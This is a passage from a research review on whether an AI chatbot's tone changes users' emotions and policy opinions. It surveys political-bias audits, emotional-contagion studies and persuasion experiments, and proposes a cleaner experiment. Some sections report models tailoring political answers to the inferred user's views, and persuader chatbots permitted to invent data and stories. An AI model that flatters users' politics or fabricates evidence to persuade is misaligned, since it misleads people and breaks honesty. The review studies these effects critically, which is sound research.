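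The auditor can't yet conclude that the model's tone favours liberals. A paragraph against rent control has to mention shortages and neglected buildings, while one in favour can mention families who keep their homes. To check whether this explains the gap, the auditor could ask people to write calm paragraphs for both sides and score those too. If those scores also differ by 0.12, the model's tone may be even.

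The prompts may also reveal the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that a model's answers to political questionnaires shifted considerably when the prompt indicated that a conservative Republican was asking. If the prompts in each pair sound as though a liberal and a conservative wrote them, the 0.12 could reflect how the model responds to each kind of user rather than to each position. Adding a version in which the user asks on behalf of someone else would help separate the two effects.

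The interval also assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. Suppose that they cover only 20 topics, with ten pairs on each, and that differences within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then almost doubles, to about 0.082, and the interval runs from -0.04 to 0.28, so the same average difference could easily be due to chance.

An average difference of zero wouldn't show that the tone was the same for both sides either. The valence scores could match even if the model wrote angrily for one side and sadly for the other, and in Small and Lerner's experiment anger and sadness moved people's welfare recommendations in opposite directions. The auditor would need to score arousal or particular emotions to detect this. The difference also doesn't measure how emotional the replies are overall, since scores of 0.12 and 0 give the same gap as scores of 0.92 and 0.80. A reply's score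 also can't show whether the reply changed anyone's opinion of rent control.

### Models' default tone

Several studies suggest that models write more calmly and positively than people. Xu and colleagues gave four models 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit texts about climate change. In one task, the models replied to each text without being given instructions. In the other, they continued the text as if they were its author.

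The Gemma model gave neutral replies to more than half of the Reddit texts in every emotional category. It kept more of the emotion when continuing a text, and 34% of angry texts stayed angry. Claude and Llama 3.3 also tended to write neutrally. Models are therefore less likely to answer an angry post with equal anger by default.

The study is less clear about whether models add anger. According to its results section, most outputs were less angry and less fearful than the originals, but according to its discussion, both emotions increased in most cases. Gemma sometimes introduced anger, for instance in 21% of its replies to texts expressing disgust. The study also compares replies with the posts they answer, not with replies written by people, and a person answering a stranger's furious post might well be calmer than whoever wrote it.

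Fazzi and colleagues tested whether models can express an emotion on request. They told 12 models to play a character in a particular mood, such as very unpleasant and very excited, then scored the replies with their classifier. The replies tended to have higher valence and lower arousal than requested. Llama 3 followed the instructions better than most. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation between requested and measured emotion was 0.72 for valence and 0.39 for arousal.

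When two characters played by models talked to each other, replies that were supposed to be negative often scored more than two steps too high on the five-step valence scale. The classifier may account for some of this difference, because models that predict ratings tend to give few extreme scores. But the characters also influenced each other. When the researchers paired a very happy character with a very unhappy one, the gap in valence shrank from about two steps to less than half a step in three of the four models. With Llama 3.2, the unhappy character quickly became more cheerful.

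Bodara and colleagues found that even neutral prompts consistently produced polite or positive replies. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) reports that 15.4% of AI replies to people with severe concerns, such as grief, were dismissively positive, compared with 7.0% of human replies.

There is less evidence on politics, but it supports the same conclusion. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), people associated Republicans with anger, disgust and fear, and Democrats with trust and joy. The models' emotional associations differed less between the parties, and Claude Haiku's barely differed.

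Most models therefore do not write an indignant reply about rent control by default, and a developer or user would probably have to ask for one. However, the models Xu and colleagues used all date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, as GPT-4o did after its 2025 update.

### What developers and outside auditors score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) deals with emotional prompts more directly than the other evaluations here. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. One mildly conservative question is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, and the charged version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

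GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** mirroring and amplifying the political stance in the prompt.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasizing one side when the user hasn't asked for that.
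- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a good reason.

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. Escalation, personal opinions and one-sided coverage were the three most common kinds of bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3.

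Charged questions also make stronger claims than mild ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the bias came from emotion. The escalation category has a similar problem because it combines tone with stance, so an indignant reply that disagreed with the user would not count. OpenAI says a model may mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, so the evaluation doesn't treat an angry tone as a fault in itself. The company checked its grader against reference answers it had prepared but didn't publish how often the grader agreed with human raters.

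OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how common bias is in political replies. If one reply in 100 were political, for example, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's evaluation the following month used 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed replies to 97% of pairs, Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, GPT-5 to 89% and Llama 4 to 66%. When the replies were arguments, the grading criteria included "emotional resonance" and "engaging tone" as well as evidence. The grader combined these into a single judgement about which reply was better, so there is no separate score for tone, and a model could pass by writing equally angry paragraphs for and against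 rent control.

The most recent evaluation to report on tone comes from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit of 160 Americans' own ChatGPT accounts just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each account answered the same political questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers.

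Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), without being told whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found a clear recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

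In these preliminary results, the researchers found no substantial difference in tone between answers with and without memory. Their comparison would not reveal any indignation present in both.

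## Whether a chatbot's tone changes how users feel

An indignant reply about rent control can change a reader's opinion through emotion only if it changes how the reader feels. The largest experiment on whether text alone can pass on an emotion took place years before ChatGPT existed.

### The Facebook experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested for emotional contagion, the spread of an emotion from one person to another, by changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw for one week in January 2012. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

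People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was a drop of 0.1 percentage points in positive words, or one word in a thousand. Pew Research Center described the findings as "not much, actually". The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, while one point on a typical 0 to 100 scale of policy support is about 0.04 standard deviations.

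Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that their effects were small. They argued that on a site as large as Facebook, even the smallest effects could mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about the total, but the effect on any one user is still small.

Measuring emotion by counting words is a bigger problem. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "I'm not happy" could count as positive. Nobody gave the users a mood questionnaire, as the psychologist John Grohol complained to BuzzFeed News. In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) later compared young adults' Facebook posts with their own reports of how they felt during the day. The number of emotion words didn't predict their feelings, but human judges' ratings of the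 posts did.

The users may also have been imitating their friends' wording. Kramer and colleagues argued that imitation couldn't explain everything, because hiding positive posts also led people to write more negative words. Panger pointed out that hiding positive posts makes negative ones a larger share of what is left. About 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. If Facebook hid half the positive posts, the negative share would rise to about 29%, assuming that no post contained both. Someone who merely copied the style of their feed would then write more negative words too.

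Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. This study has the same weakness, because it measured what people wrote and not how they felt. Friends' posts also contain news, which can sadden people whatever its tone.

The experiment also caused an outcry because Facebook hadn't asked users for their consent. Verma wrote on behalf of the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The later chatbot studies recruited volunteers, so researchers could also ask them about their mood.

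### Happiness after talking to GPT-4

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4 about personal topics such as gratitude, guilt and hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics, spending about a minute on each. After every conversation or entry, participants rated how happy they were at that moment from 0 to 100.

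On nine of the twelve topics compared, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journalling. The chatbot's advantage was 6.84 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones. People were fairly unhappy after writing alone about a time when someone hurt them, and less unhappy after talking to GPT-4 about it.

Heffner and colleagues don't describe assigning people to the two groups at random. The chatbot users were on average almost eight years older than the other group, and fewer of them were women. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and depression. The two groups' writing also had much the same tone before the chatbot users had seen any reply, which makes it less likely that the chatbot users were simply more cheerful people.

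It's harder to say what about the conversation helped. The chatbot users rated their happiness about five minutes after the topic came up, and the journal writers after about one minute, so the chatbot users had longer to recover from an unpleasant memory. They also received questions, suggestions and attention. GPT-4 was instructed to be empathic, with no colder version for comparison. The study therefore supports the claim that talking to a kind chatbot can improve mood, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from tone.

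### Predicting one message from the last

Heffner and colleagues also studied how tone changed within conversations. Separate copies of GPT-4 scored messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, but it was more positive with cheerful users than with gloomy ones. On negative topics, both user and chatbot became more positive as the conversation went on.

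To see who was following whom, the researchers used a *cross-lagged* model, which predicts each party's next message from both parties' previous messages. It consists of two equations, shown here without their constant terms:

- User's next score = 0.21 × user's previous score + 0.35 × chatbot's previous score
- Chatbot's next score = 0.18 × chatbot's previous score + 0.35 × user's previous score

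If two users write equally gloomy messages and one gets a reply that scores 4 while the other gets one that scores 6, the model predicts that the second user's next message will score 0.7 points higher (0.35 times the 2-point difference). The influence appears equally strong in both directions. On negative topics, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 68.6% of what the model could explain about the user's next message, compared with 46.1% on positive topics.

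Nobody randomly varied the chatbot's tone, so its cheerfulness may not be what made users more cheerful. Something else could have affected both. Suppose a user describing a breakup mentions that their sister has been a great help. The message scores as gloomy overall, but GPT-4 picks up on the sister and replies warmly. The user then writes more about her, and the next message scores higher. The warm reply predicts the change, but the user might have gone on to talk about the sister anyway.

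The reply's content could also matter. "How might you be kinder to yourself?" invites a more positive answer than "What went wrong?", even in the same tone. The equations predict the wording of the next message, which only imperfectly reflects how its writer feels.

The researchers related the scores directly to happiness. When they considered both parties' tone together, a chatbot score one point higher went with 0.94 more points of happiness out of 100, and a user score one point higher went with 1.19 more. In another of their models, the tone of the user's first message, written before the chatbot had replied, predicted happiness more strongly than how far the user's tone had shifted by the last message. If the same is true of politics, a tenant's initial mood may matter more than the tone of the chatbot's answer.

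### Engaging and neutral voices over 28 days

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closer to isolating tone, because the researchers chose the chatbot's manner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

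The two voices differed only in their written instructions. The engaging voice was told to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The neutral voice was told to be formal and keep the same tone whatever the user's emotions. The table shows some of the differences that followed. Its last three rows compare each voice with text after accounting for time spent.

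| | Engaging voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 6.16 minutes | 5.56 minutes |
| Share of replies that were empathetic | 42.7% | 28.5% |
| More common conversations | Small talk | Advice and explanations |
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | 0.03 lower than text | 0.04 lower than text |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | 0.11 lower than text | 0.07 lower than text |
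| Problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5) | 0.04 lower than text | 0.03 lower than text |

The voices' benefits over text were tiny, and the voices differed even less from each other. The benefits also faded among people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day. With longer daily use, people with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than text users. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, and people who are already withdrawn may talk to a chatbot more.

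The engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one, but users expressed similar levels of feeling to both, and those with the neutral voice used at least as many emotional words. If emotions spread easily from chatbots to people, users of the engaging voice should have become more expressive. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, an overview of the same trial, found no significant evidence that users' behaviour changed with the model's personality.

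This counts against strong emotional contagion, although people can feel an emotion without expressing it. Participants' daily ratings of their emotional state, including valence and arousal, would be a better test, but the trial's main results are about loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use. The instructions also changed the topics of conversation as well as the tone, since the engaging voice drew people into small talk and the neutral one into practical questions. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't show whether using it at all made people feel better.

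A few of the impersonal topics were nearly political. One was whether recycling is effective against climate change, and another was a request for ChatGPT to argue the opposing side of a current event. Researchers could run a similar trial and ask people how angry or worried they felt after such conversations.

People's reactions to warmth also seem to depend on whether they want it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Both were told to be empathetic. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a person's. A tenant who wants figures on rents may likewise find a sympathetic reply irritating.

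### Anger, blame and praise directed at ChatGPT

How users address a chatbot can also affect their own mood, or at least their manner. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) told American supervisors to express anger, blame, praise or no emotion while working with GPT-4o. The blame group told it to feel ashamed of its answers, and the praise group told it to feel proud. The supervisors first had ChatGPT draft and improve a toy company's statement about a product that had made children ill, then asked it whether the company should warn customers if doing so could lead to the loss of 200 jobs.

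Afterwards, each participant wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten a safety test. Two raters, who didn't know which group each writer had been in, scored 151 emails from 1 to 5. Negative emotion averaged 2.21 in emails from participants who had blamed ChatGPT and 1.38 in emails from those who had praised it. Hostility averaged 2.08 and 1.21, and disappointment 2.78 and 1.61.

These are sizeable gaps on a five-point scale, but the paper reports them only between blame and praise, so they could mean that blaming a chatbot makes people harsher, that praising it makes them kinder, or both. The paper reports no such carry-over from anger. The researchers also didn't measure mood. Someone who has just typed "you should be ashamed" several times may write a harsh email out of habit, without feeling angrier.

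ChatGPT's answers also changed with the user's tone. Raters saw more improvement in the toy company's statement after praise (3.70 out of 5) or anger (3.53) than after neutral requests (2.84). On the dilemma, according to the results section, ChatGPT put less weight on the public interest when users were angry and less on the company's interests when they blamed it. According to the abstract, however, anger reduced the weight on the company's interests. The evidence for either version is not strong, because the overall differences were borderline and GPT-4o did the scoring.

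The emails are more relevant to policy. A tenant who spends ten minutes berating a chatbot about rent control might then write a harsher message to the council because of their own tone, even if every reply was calm.

### How large and lasting the changes are

We can roughly estimate the effect from Heffner and colleagues' figures. If an indignant reply scored four points lower than a calm one on their tone scale, users' happiness would be slightly less than four points lower out of 100. This assumes that the association is entirely causal and that a pattern found in personal conversations also holds for conversations about rent control.

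Nobody has shown that a chatbot's tone has a lasting effect on how users feel. Heffner and colleagues asked about happiness immediately after each conversation and didn't follow people up. In Bernays and colleagues' study, participants wrote their emails in the same session. The 28-day trial lasted longer, but we can't infer much from a month of daily use about how someone feels an hour after reading one reply.

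None of these studies measured anger or fear about a political question, and a happiness rating doesn't distinguish anger from fear. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues that did measure anger. A polite chatbot provoked the least anger, and direct tones produced negative reactions. But people may have been angry with the chatbot rather than about a political question such as rents.

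Cheerfulness may spread more predictably than negative emotion. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports a test with about 20 people, too few to settle the matter. When a conversational agent tried to engage with emotions such as disgust or anger, people ended up in a wide mix of states, including attentive, sad and calm. When it aimed for happiness, most ended up happy or in another positive state.

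The larger chatbot studies used GPT-4 (in conversations from December 2023 and January 2024), GPT-4o and, in one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers told these models to be empathic, engaging or neutral, or gave no instructions about tone, but never told them to be indignant or alarmed. So the best-supported effect is that a kind chatbot leaves people in a somewhat better mood, especially after an unpleasant topic. An ordinary conversation may therefore calm the furious tenant. If anger makes people look for someone to blame, a calmer tenant might judge the landlord and the council less harshly, and the chatbot's friendly default tone could affect policy opinions too.

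## Whether tone changes opinions when the argument stays the same

A chatbot's tone may change how people feel without changing their policy opinions. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same facts and recommendation in different tones, as in the two rent control replies. Few experiments come close, and in all of them something else changed along with the tone. Their results suggest that tone has at most a small effect on policy opinions, but are too imprecise to rule out a difference of two or three points on a 100-point scale.

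### Emotional appeals and other arguments

Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, studied 632 Americans' opinions on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Some wrote a paragraph about the question on their own. The others chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which always argued for a legal market. Depending on the group, it appealed to the good of society, appealed to people's right to make decisions about their own bodies, appealed to emotion, or told a story.

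Support rose in all four chatbot groups. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average increase was 0.55 points after the two moral arguments and 0.58 after the emotional appeals and stories. On a 0 to 100 scale, both increases are about 7 points, and they differ by less than half a point. The margin of error on that difference is about 3 points either way, so one kind of argument could still be noticeably more persuasive.

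The emotional replies also made different arguments. When a user objected that a market would exploit the poor, the chatbot that appealed to the good of society answered that regulation could ensure fair compensation. The emotional chatbot told the user to think of families torn apart by kidney disease before it mentioned regulation. If its arguments were weaker, its moving tone may have made up for that, and the similar totals would not show either effect.

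Sheen asked the same people again after one, seven and 18 weeks. Sheen concludes that only stories still had an effect at seven weeks, because only that group's change was statistically significant. But the standardized changes at seven weeks were similar: 0.22 for stories, 0.19 for the good of society, 0.18 for emotional appeals and 0.14 for individual rights. By then, the chatbot groups combined had not changed reliably more than the people who wrote a paragraph. A separate experiment in the thesis, on free trade, varied which political party the chatbot cited, not how emotional it was.

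A newer experiment covers housing, a subject close to rent control. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 1,992 Americans discuss it with GPT-4.1, which they randomly assigned to use either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, participants gave their opinions on denser housing, zoning reform and new construction. They also chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform.

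The researchers were testing whether a warning protects people from persuasion, so their main results compare people who saw one with people who didn't. The warning explained that chatbots can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Across the housing experiment and another on 15 other political questions, it roughly halved the change in opinion. Its effect didn't vary detectably between factual and emotional appeals or from question to question. This doesn't support the idea that emotional appeals are harder to guard against than factual ones. But the test could have missed a difference, and only two of the 32 estimates it pooled came from the housing experiment.

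Even a clear advantage for emotional appeals in that experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of tone, because a model told to appeal to emotion also chooses different things to say. Similarly, the no-facts prompt in the election experiments removed reasoning as well as facts.

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an emotional prompt stirs emotion. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced the effect each of the eight strategies was meant to produce, and most strategies scored highest on their own intended effect. This suggests that a chatbot can arouse feelings about a political cause when told to. But the strategies' effects on support for the petitions ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies didn't reliably change opinions.

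### Gloomy and cheerful fundraisers

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's mood more directly. 360 people in the UK and the EU each spent three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which played a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The fundraiser had one of eight personalities, each combining three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

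A few messages from a pessimistic chatbot put people in a worse mood, at least right after the conversation. Valence fell by 1.85 points on the Self-Assessment Manikin, while arousal didn't change. People also trusted the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less and rated them 0.37 points less competent.

According to the paper, the chatbot's overall personality did not affect donations, yet people who had a pessimistic chatbot tended to donate more. These results seem to conflict, but they come from different tests of the same donations. One test looked for any difference among the eight personalities, with about 45 people in each group. If personality made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 7% of the time. The other test compared all 178 people who had a pessimistic chatbot with all 182 who had an optimistic one. Larger groups make a consistent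 difference easier to detect, and the corresponding probability in this test was about 5%.

So the tests don't contradict each other, but neither gives strong evidence. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, and the p-value for pessimism is just above that before rounding. Genç and colleagues ran the same test for authority and reasoning style, and with three independent tests, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold by luck is about 14%. Pessimism also explained only about 1% of the variation in donations.

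The tendency looks even less dependable in a second task, where participants split €10 between the wildlife charity and one they already liked. They gave the wildlife charity the largest share when the pessimistic, emotional chatbot was submissive, but one of the two smallest when it was authoritative.

Mood doesn't explain the donations well either. People gave about €0.52 more for each additional point of valence. If that relationship were causal, the pessimistic chatbots, which lowered valence by 1.85 points, should have reduced donations by almost €1, but donations rose if anything. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood. That could still be true if cheerful people are generally more generous, but the experiment didn't test it.

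The pessimistic and optimistic chatbots differed in content as well as tone. The pessimistic ones were told to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones were told to focus on success stories. All of them were allowed to make up realistic data and stories. A donation also differs from a policy preference, since someone can donate to a wildlife charity and still oppose a law that protects habitats.

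### Letters from 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on climate change that measured support for policies among 1,654 American parents. The parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a formal report. Others read a letter written by GPT-4 in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child, whose name, age and location they had supplied. The report and both kinds of letter drew on the same climate projections.

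The letters did not increase support for a package of climate policies. With support converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the stranger's letter changed it by -0.2 points compared with the report (95% interval -3.3 to 3.0), and the child's letter changed it by -0.8 points (95% interval -4.2 to 2.3). Donations to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points more common after the letters, but this difference could be due to chance.

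Readers of the letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050 than readers of the report did, but about as much fear, hope, guilt and motivation to act. The child's letter made people slightly less relaxed. Yet people who felt more afraid or motivated supported the policies more. Each extra point of motivation on a five-point scale went with 0.57 more points of support on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of fear with 0.25 more.

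More frightening letters might not have worked either. People who already support climate policy may feel more motivated because they support it, in which case making someone feel motivated wouldn't change their opinion. The researchers also asked how participants felt about climate change in general. Many people have had such feelings for years, and one letter is unlikely to change them much.

The letters also increased empathy, and people with more empathy supported the policies more, but overall support didn't rise. The paper's explanation is that something else about the letters may have lowered support. Letter readers thought the good future was less likely than report readers did, and people may be less willing to pay for a goal that seems out of reach. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if empathy doesn't cause support.

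The letters differed from the report in more than tone, since they also had a narrator and scenes from daily life. The researchers had planned to analyse only people who opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started out about equal, this rule excluded more people from the letter groups than from the report group. The remaining letter readers may have been more patient or more interested in the climate, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

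### Accurate summaries with a slant

Some AI-written texts have changed political opinions without making false claims. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice.

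The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The table also shows the differences on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 2.5 points more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 5 points more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 3 points more conservative |

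The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, but the conservative summaries had a reliable effect only on conservative readers.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the versions differed in framing, tone and emphasis. Any of these could have changed opinions, so the 5-point effect can't be attributed to tone alone. The researchers also didn't measure how readers felt.

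Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they probably would have found no effect with well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, because many people already have firm opinions about them. Rent control may fall between well-known and obscure topics, since many people have heard of it but few know the research.

Framing can also affect opinions about a specific policy. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same budget facts, but one used them to argue for cuts, one used them to argue for increases, and one was neutral. On average, people moved towards the position their chatbot argued for. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted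 the one that favoured increases.

The chatbots in this study differed in stance as well as framing, and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, mostly because they hadn't finished. Even so, the result suggests that studies of tone should hold constant the values a reply appeals to as well as its facts, because an indignant reply that also appeals to different values could change opinions because of those values alone.

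### Friendliness and new information

Researchers can also change what a chatbot talks about while keeping it polite. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) did this in several of the five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. In one, 679 Democrats each spent ten minutes either talking about environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical Republican, arguing with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or playing the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, they rated how warmly they felt towards Republicans from 0 to 100. The average was 29.2 after the political conversation, 17.0 after cats and dogs, and 17.1 after the game.

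An AI model then scored 4,012 conversations from four of the studies for information, friendliness and empathy. In the video game study, the cats-and-dogs chatbot was about as friendly as the Republican one and slightly more empathetic, so friendliness can't explain the 12-point gap. In two later studies, the political chatbots were friendlier and more empathetic than the cats-and-dogs chatbot, so manner may have contributed there. But in all three studies, the biggest difference was that the political chatbots said things that contradicted stereotypes about the other party.

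That difference is partly built into the design, because a chatbot arguing about cats has no reason to correct anyone's beliefs about Republicans. To find out how much friendliness matters, the researchers would have to compare a friendly Republican chatbot with a curt one that makes the same points. They also measured warmth towards a party, not support for any environmental policy. In a study that followed people up, most of that warmth was gone within a week, with the effect falling from 9.75 points to 1.03.

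*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) used a GPT-5.1 chatbot that argued about politics in either an adversarial manner, with openings like "No offense, but...", or a collaborative one, with openings like "Help me see what I'm missing...". But the participants' task changed along with the chatbot's manner. Some participants could win £1 by changing the adversarial chatbot's mind, or by showing the collaborative one its blind spots. The study is also about attitudes between political groups, not support for policies.

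### An experiment that changes only tone

None of these experiments randomizes tone while keeping facts, framing and stance fixed, and measures both emotion and support for a policy. A better one could start with a calm reply like the one about rent control. The researchers would list its claims and rewrite it indignantly, keeping the claims, their order and the approximate length. Other people would then say how emotional each version sounds, what it recommends and how firmly. If they think the indignant version makes a stronger recommendation, the researchers would revise it.

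This check matters because readers don't always notice the tone researchers intend. When Genç and colleagues tested their chatbots on 193 people beforehand, 89% could tell whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive.

The experiment should cover several policies, so that one odd phrase can't determine the result, and include replies on both sides of each. Suppose support for rent control averages 55 after a calm reply in favour and 45 after a calm reply against. If indignation puts people in a bad mood that makes them rate the policy lower, both averages might fall by 0.75, to 54.25 and 44.25. If indignation instead makes the argument more convincing, the averages might be 55.75 and 44.25. Researchers who tested only the reply against rent control would get 44.25 either way and couldn't tell which explanation was right.

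The effect of tone is easier to isolate in a single reply than in a conversation. A user who reads an indignant reply may answer differently from one who reads a calm reply, so after a few messages the two conversations may no longer contain the same facts. Once researchers have measured the effect in single replies, they can test whether conversations make it larger or smaller.

Participants would rate each policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Hackenburg and colleagues asked three questions per issue in their experiments on 707 issues, which makes the ratings less noisy than a single question would. Participants would also answer separate questions about anger, fear, sadness, hope and trust in the chatbot. Researchers should ask about mood before participants read, because DeSteno and colleagues found that sad and angry readers respond to different appeals.

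Asking participants about their emotions before they rate the policy may make them notice that the reply annoyed them and correct for it, which would hide the effect of tone. If the question comes after the rating, the annoyance may have faded. The simplest solution is to ask half the participants in each order and compare the results.

Randomizing tone would show whether it changes users' emotions and policy opinions. It wouldn't prove that the emotions changed the opinions, because an indignant tone could also change opinions by affecting trust. To test the role of emotion, researchers would have to change people's mood in some other way, such as with a film clip about an unrelated subject, and see whether opinions change by the expected amount.

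### How many people it would need

The effect of tone on policy support could be small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an indignant tone worsens people's mood by 0.3 standard deviations, and that worsening mood by one standard deviation lowers support for a policy by 0.1 standard deviations. The tone would then lower support by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is 0.75 points if policy support has a standard deviation of 25 points.

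The number of people needed for each tone is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the gap the researchers want to detect, and s is the standard deviation of people's opinions after adjusting for their earlier ratings. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

If s is 15 points and d is 0.75, the researchers would need about 6,300 people per tone, or 12,600 in total. Half of each group could read replies in favour of a policy and the other half replies against it. An s of 15 requires a correlation of 0.8 between the ratings before and after. If the researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, s would be 25 and they would need about 17,400 people per tone.

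The result depends heavily on the invented inputs:

| Effect of tone on mood (standard deviations) | Effect of mood on support (standard deviations) | Effect of tone on support (points) | People needed per tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 56,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 6,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1,600 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 400 |

Existing experiments don't show which row is closest to the truth. The pessimistic fundraisers probably changed people's mood by more than 0.3 standard deviations, but they also talked about death. The climate letters hardly changed fear. There is even less evidence for the second column, because both studies report only correlations between feelings and decisions.

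The calculation also assumes that everyone finishes the experiment, that tone works about equally well on every policy, and that it affects support only through mood. The last assumption is the least realistic. If people also trust an indignant chatbot less, and this moves support 0.5 points in the opposite direction, the overall effect is only 0.25 points and the researchers need 56,500 people per tone.

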